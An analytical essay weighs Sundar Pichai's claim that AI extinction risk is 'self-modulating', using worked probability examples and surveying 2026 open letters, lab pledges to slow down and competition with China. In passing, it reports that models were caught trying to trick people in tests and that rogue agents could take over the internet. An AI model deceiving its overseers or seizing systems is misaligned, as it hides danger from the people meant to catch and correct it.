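On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pichai said he was optimistic because the risk is "self-modulating". He argued that although humanity is much harder to organise than a company, everyone would unite against the risk if p(doom) were high enough.

Pichai can consistently call the risk high and stay optimistic only if these judgments are about different quantities. If a p(doom) figure already accounts for people's response and is still high, that response isn't expected to be enough, and there is no reason for optimism.

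Some invented numbers show how both statements can be true. Suppose the underlying risk is 30%, and a timely response would remove four fifths of it. If people are certain to respond in time, 6% remains. If they are only 50% likely to, the remaining risk is halfway between 6% and 30%, which is 18%. In general:

remaining risk = underlying risk × (1 − chance of a timely response × share of the risk it removes)

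For the risk to fall from 30% to 10%, Fridman's own p(doom), a timely response would have to be about 83% likely. So someone who accepts a high underlying risk can be optimistic only if they are very confident in the response.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar distinction in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years, and the chance of one from AI at 1 in 10. He assumed that people would start to take the risks much more seriously, and wrote that his estimates would otherwise have been substantially higher. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected humanity to remove before pulling the trigger. Like Pichai, Ord expected humanity to rally, but he still thought a 1 in 6 risk would remain.

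A self-modulating risk also needn't fall to zero, because people who act only when they are frightened will stop when they no longer are. If most of them accept a 5% risk, it may settle near 5%. Pichai didn't say what level he would accept.

### Would people respond in time?

Pichai's reasoning has some historical support. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters too often imagine people sleepwalking into a disaster that they would work hard to avoid. One of his examples was the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Programmers spent years fixing the software, and little went wrong.

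But the millennium bug was an unusually easy problem to rally against. Everyone knew the deadline, programmers knew the remedy, and a company that paid for repairs protected its own systems whatever its competitors did. AI is harder in each of these respects, and its danger is also harder to see.

**Is the danger visible?** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it obvious to everyone that it was time to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes reacting socially safe. The public warnings of 2026, described below, are closer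 to an alarm than he expected. But an AI system might also hide the danger. Allen and VandeHei noted in their Axios column that engineers had repeatedly caught models trying to trick people in tests, and a model that succeeded would give no warning.

Pichai said that humanity would align "at some point", which could be too late. In May 2026 he told the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that he couldn't predict whether AGI was three to five years away or five to ten, but that recent progress suggested the nearer range (*Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026, unofficial transcript). International agreements often take years to negotiate. If AGI quickly improves itself into ASI, as Fridman presumed, the most convincing evidence of danger may come when there is the least time to act on it.

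**Can states and companies coordinate?** Nearly everyone wants civilisation to survive, but sharing that aim is not enough to make them coordinate. Axios reported that when the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, was asked in 2025 whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause if America did, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. For this reason, two governments could keep racing even if both feared extinction. CNA (2026), the Singaporean broadcaster, cited an expert who thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

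Pichai's comparison with a large organisation makes the difficulty clearer. Later in the Fridman interview, he likened merging Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to combining Stanford and MIT, and said that it took a while and gave him a few sleepless nights. He also described ending arguments at Google by making a decision and asking people to "disagree and commit", which nobody can do for the United States and China.

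Pichai said that if humanity puts its mind to a problem, "whatever it is, I think we can get there". This is too strong, since nearly everybody wants a cure for cancer and decades of well-funded research have not produced a general one. For AI, one possible remedy is to slow development until safety research catches up. But in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to do this deliberately. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. According to The Decoder, he signed anyway because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response to a crisis. The rally Pichai expects could well be panicked, since he thinks it will start when the risk is high.

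A timely and effective response requires all four conditions, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all four would hold only 41% of the time. In the invented example, the remaining risk would then be about 20%. That estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because a late or partial response could still remove some of the danger.

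### The risk of doom without AI

Fridman offered Pichai a second reason for optimism. He said that people can destroy civilisation in other ways, and that AI might make them smarter and kinder and ease the resource shortages that often lead to war. A fair assessment should therefore compare p(doom) with AI to p(doom) without it. Pichai agreed and said it would be good to have AI's help with the toughest problems.

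This is a good argument against never building advanced AI, but a weak one against building it more slowly. Ord's estimates for all the risks other than AI add up to roughly 9% over a century, or a little under one percentage point per decade if spread evenly. On those figures, a ten-year delay would improve the odds of survival if it cut the risk from AI by more than one percentage point. The estimates are rough judgements, and AI might increase some of the other risks, such as engineered pandemics, as well as reduce them. Neither Fridman nor Pichai discussed the downsides of a delay.

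### What Pichai has said before and since

Pichai had made a similar argument two years earlier. In April 2023, Scott Pelley of CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether society was prepared for what was coming (CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). Pichai replied that institutions seemed to adapt more slowly than the technology was developing, but that he was optimistic because so many people had started worrying so early. In the same interview he called for regulation, including laws against harmful deepfake videos (Fortune, 2023).

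A few weeks before that, Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Pichai liked the spirit of the letter but did not commit to a pause, according to *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023). When asked on Hard Fork why he couldn't just email his engineers to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. He also acknowledged that the destruction of humanity was possible, which is a much milder claim than calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

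In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". TIME reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed it. Pichai does not appear to have signed it, but this is weak evidence about his beliefs, since the head of a listed company has other reasons to be careful about what he signs.

When he returned to Hard Fork in May 2026, Pichai came closer to explaining how a rally would start. He called the public debate about AI healthy, because democracies need citizens to make their preferences known and "that's what causes action in society". He thought AI was not yet improving itself in the full sense researchers mean. He said laboratories approaching that point should consult people well outside their own organizations and avoid racing one another. He also supported the government's plans for overseeing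 new models, as long as they didn't slow things down too much.

Pichai's message to staff on 5 August, in his and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), was quite different in tone. "We have to accelerate all this work," he wrote, eight days after the employees' open letter. He also gave Hassabis more time to shape the future of AGI, so he was evidently trying to guide the technology as well as speed it up. But he did not mention slowing down. When the heads of rival companies supported a slowdown that September, Hassabis spoke for Google, and Pichai does not seem to have taken a public position of his own that autumn.

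### Does expecting a rally weaken it?

A forecast of disaster can frighten people into preventing it, but a forecast that others will prevent it can give them less reason to help. This is a problem for public pressure, because one more worried voter makes little difference and it is easy to leave the work to others.

A laboratory deciding whether to slow down has nearly the opposite incentive. If it slows down alone, it falls behind while its competitors continue. By Pichai's reasoning in 2023, it should stop only if it expects its competitors to stop too, so expecting others to rally would make it more willing to join them.

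Pichai is better placed than almost anyone to start a collective response to the risk. His company builds some of the most advanced AI systems, and restraint by the laboratories would have to be a large part of any response. Yet the phrase "humanity rising up to meet that moment" doesn't commit Google to any action. His faith in humanity would be more convincing if he had said what Google would do, and at what level of danger.

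### What his colleagues say

Hassabis has been more specific. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body to test the most advanced models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed it, according to Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said in October that existential risks must be taken seriously and that AI's capabilities should not advance faster than the management of its risks (Kanchwala (2026), in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*). Lila Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, has called the risk "not zero", which is compatible with almost any estimate and so much less informative than Pichai's "pretty high".

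Some of the laboratory's researchers are more alarmed. Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's head of AI safety signed the July letter. A copy of the list made on the day of publication by a user called akrolsmir (2026) includes 191 Google employees among 1,134 signatories. In September, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had resigned from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on making AI systems follow people's intentions. He warned that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to control them, according to Weisberg (2026) in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

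### Has a rally begun?

People in the industry and the wider public were clearly more worried by the autumn of 2026. The July letter was an early sign. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. That request was more cautious than some headlines suggested, such as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026).

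The warnings became more urgent in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and wrote that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026)). The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing. Days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

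Then, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. This is better evidence than the endorsements, since delaying a share sale has a financial cost.

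In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

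So far, though, the rally has consisted mostly of statements. Congress has not passed the Sanders and Casar bill, and no law or treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. The companies have not agreed on how to measure capability either. OpenAI suggested measuring it by how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

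Competition with China also limits how much the American companies are willing to slow down. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed. That lead may be short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. David Sacks, a former Trump official, doubted that the companies meant to slow down, and effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. Cheng (2026) also questioned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* whether September was a real turning point, since other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

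Google's own conduct supports that doubt. In August, Siegler had compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, with the leading laboratories seeming to hold back without a formal agreement. By 18 November Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. That pace is hard to describe as slowing down, though it doesn't prove that the laboratory is neglecting safety. Alphabet's spending plans also suggest that it isn't slowing down. In October its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that capital expenditure would "increase significantly" in 2027, Huamani (2026) reported in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.
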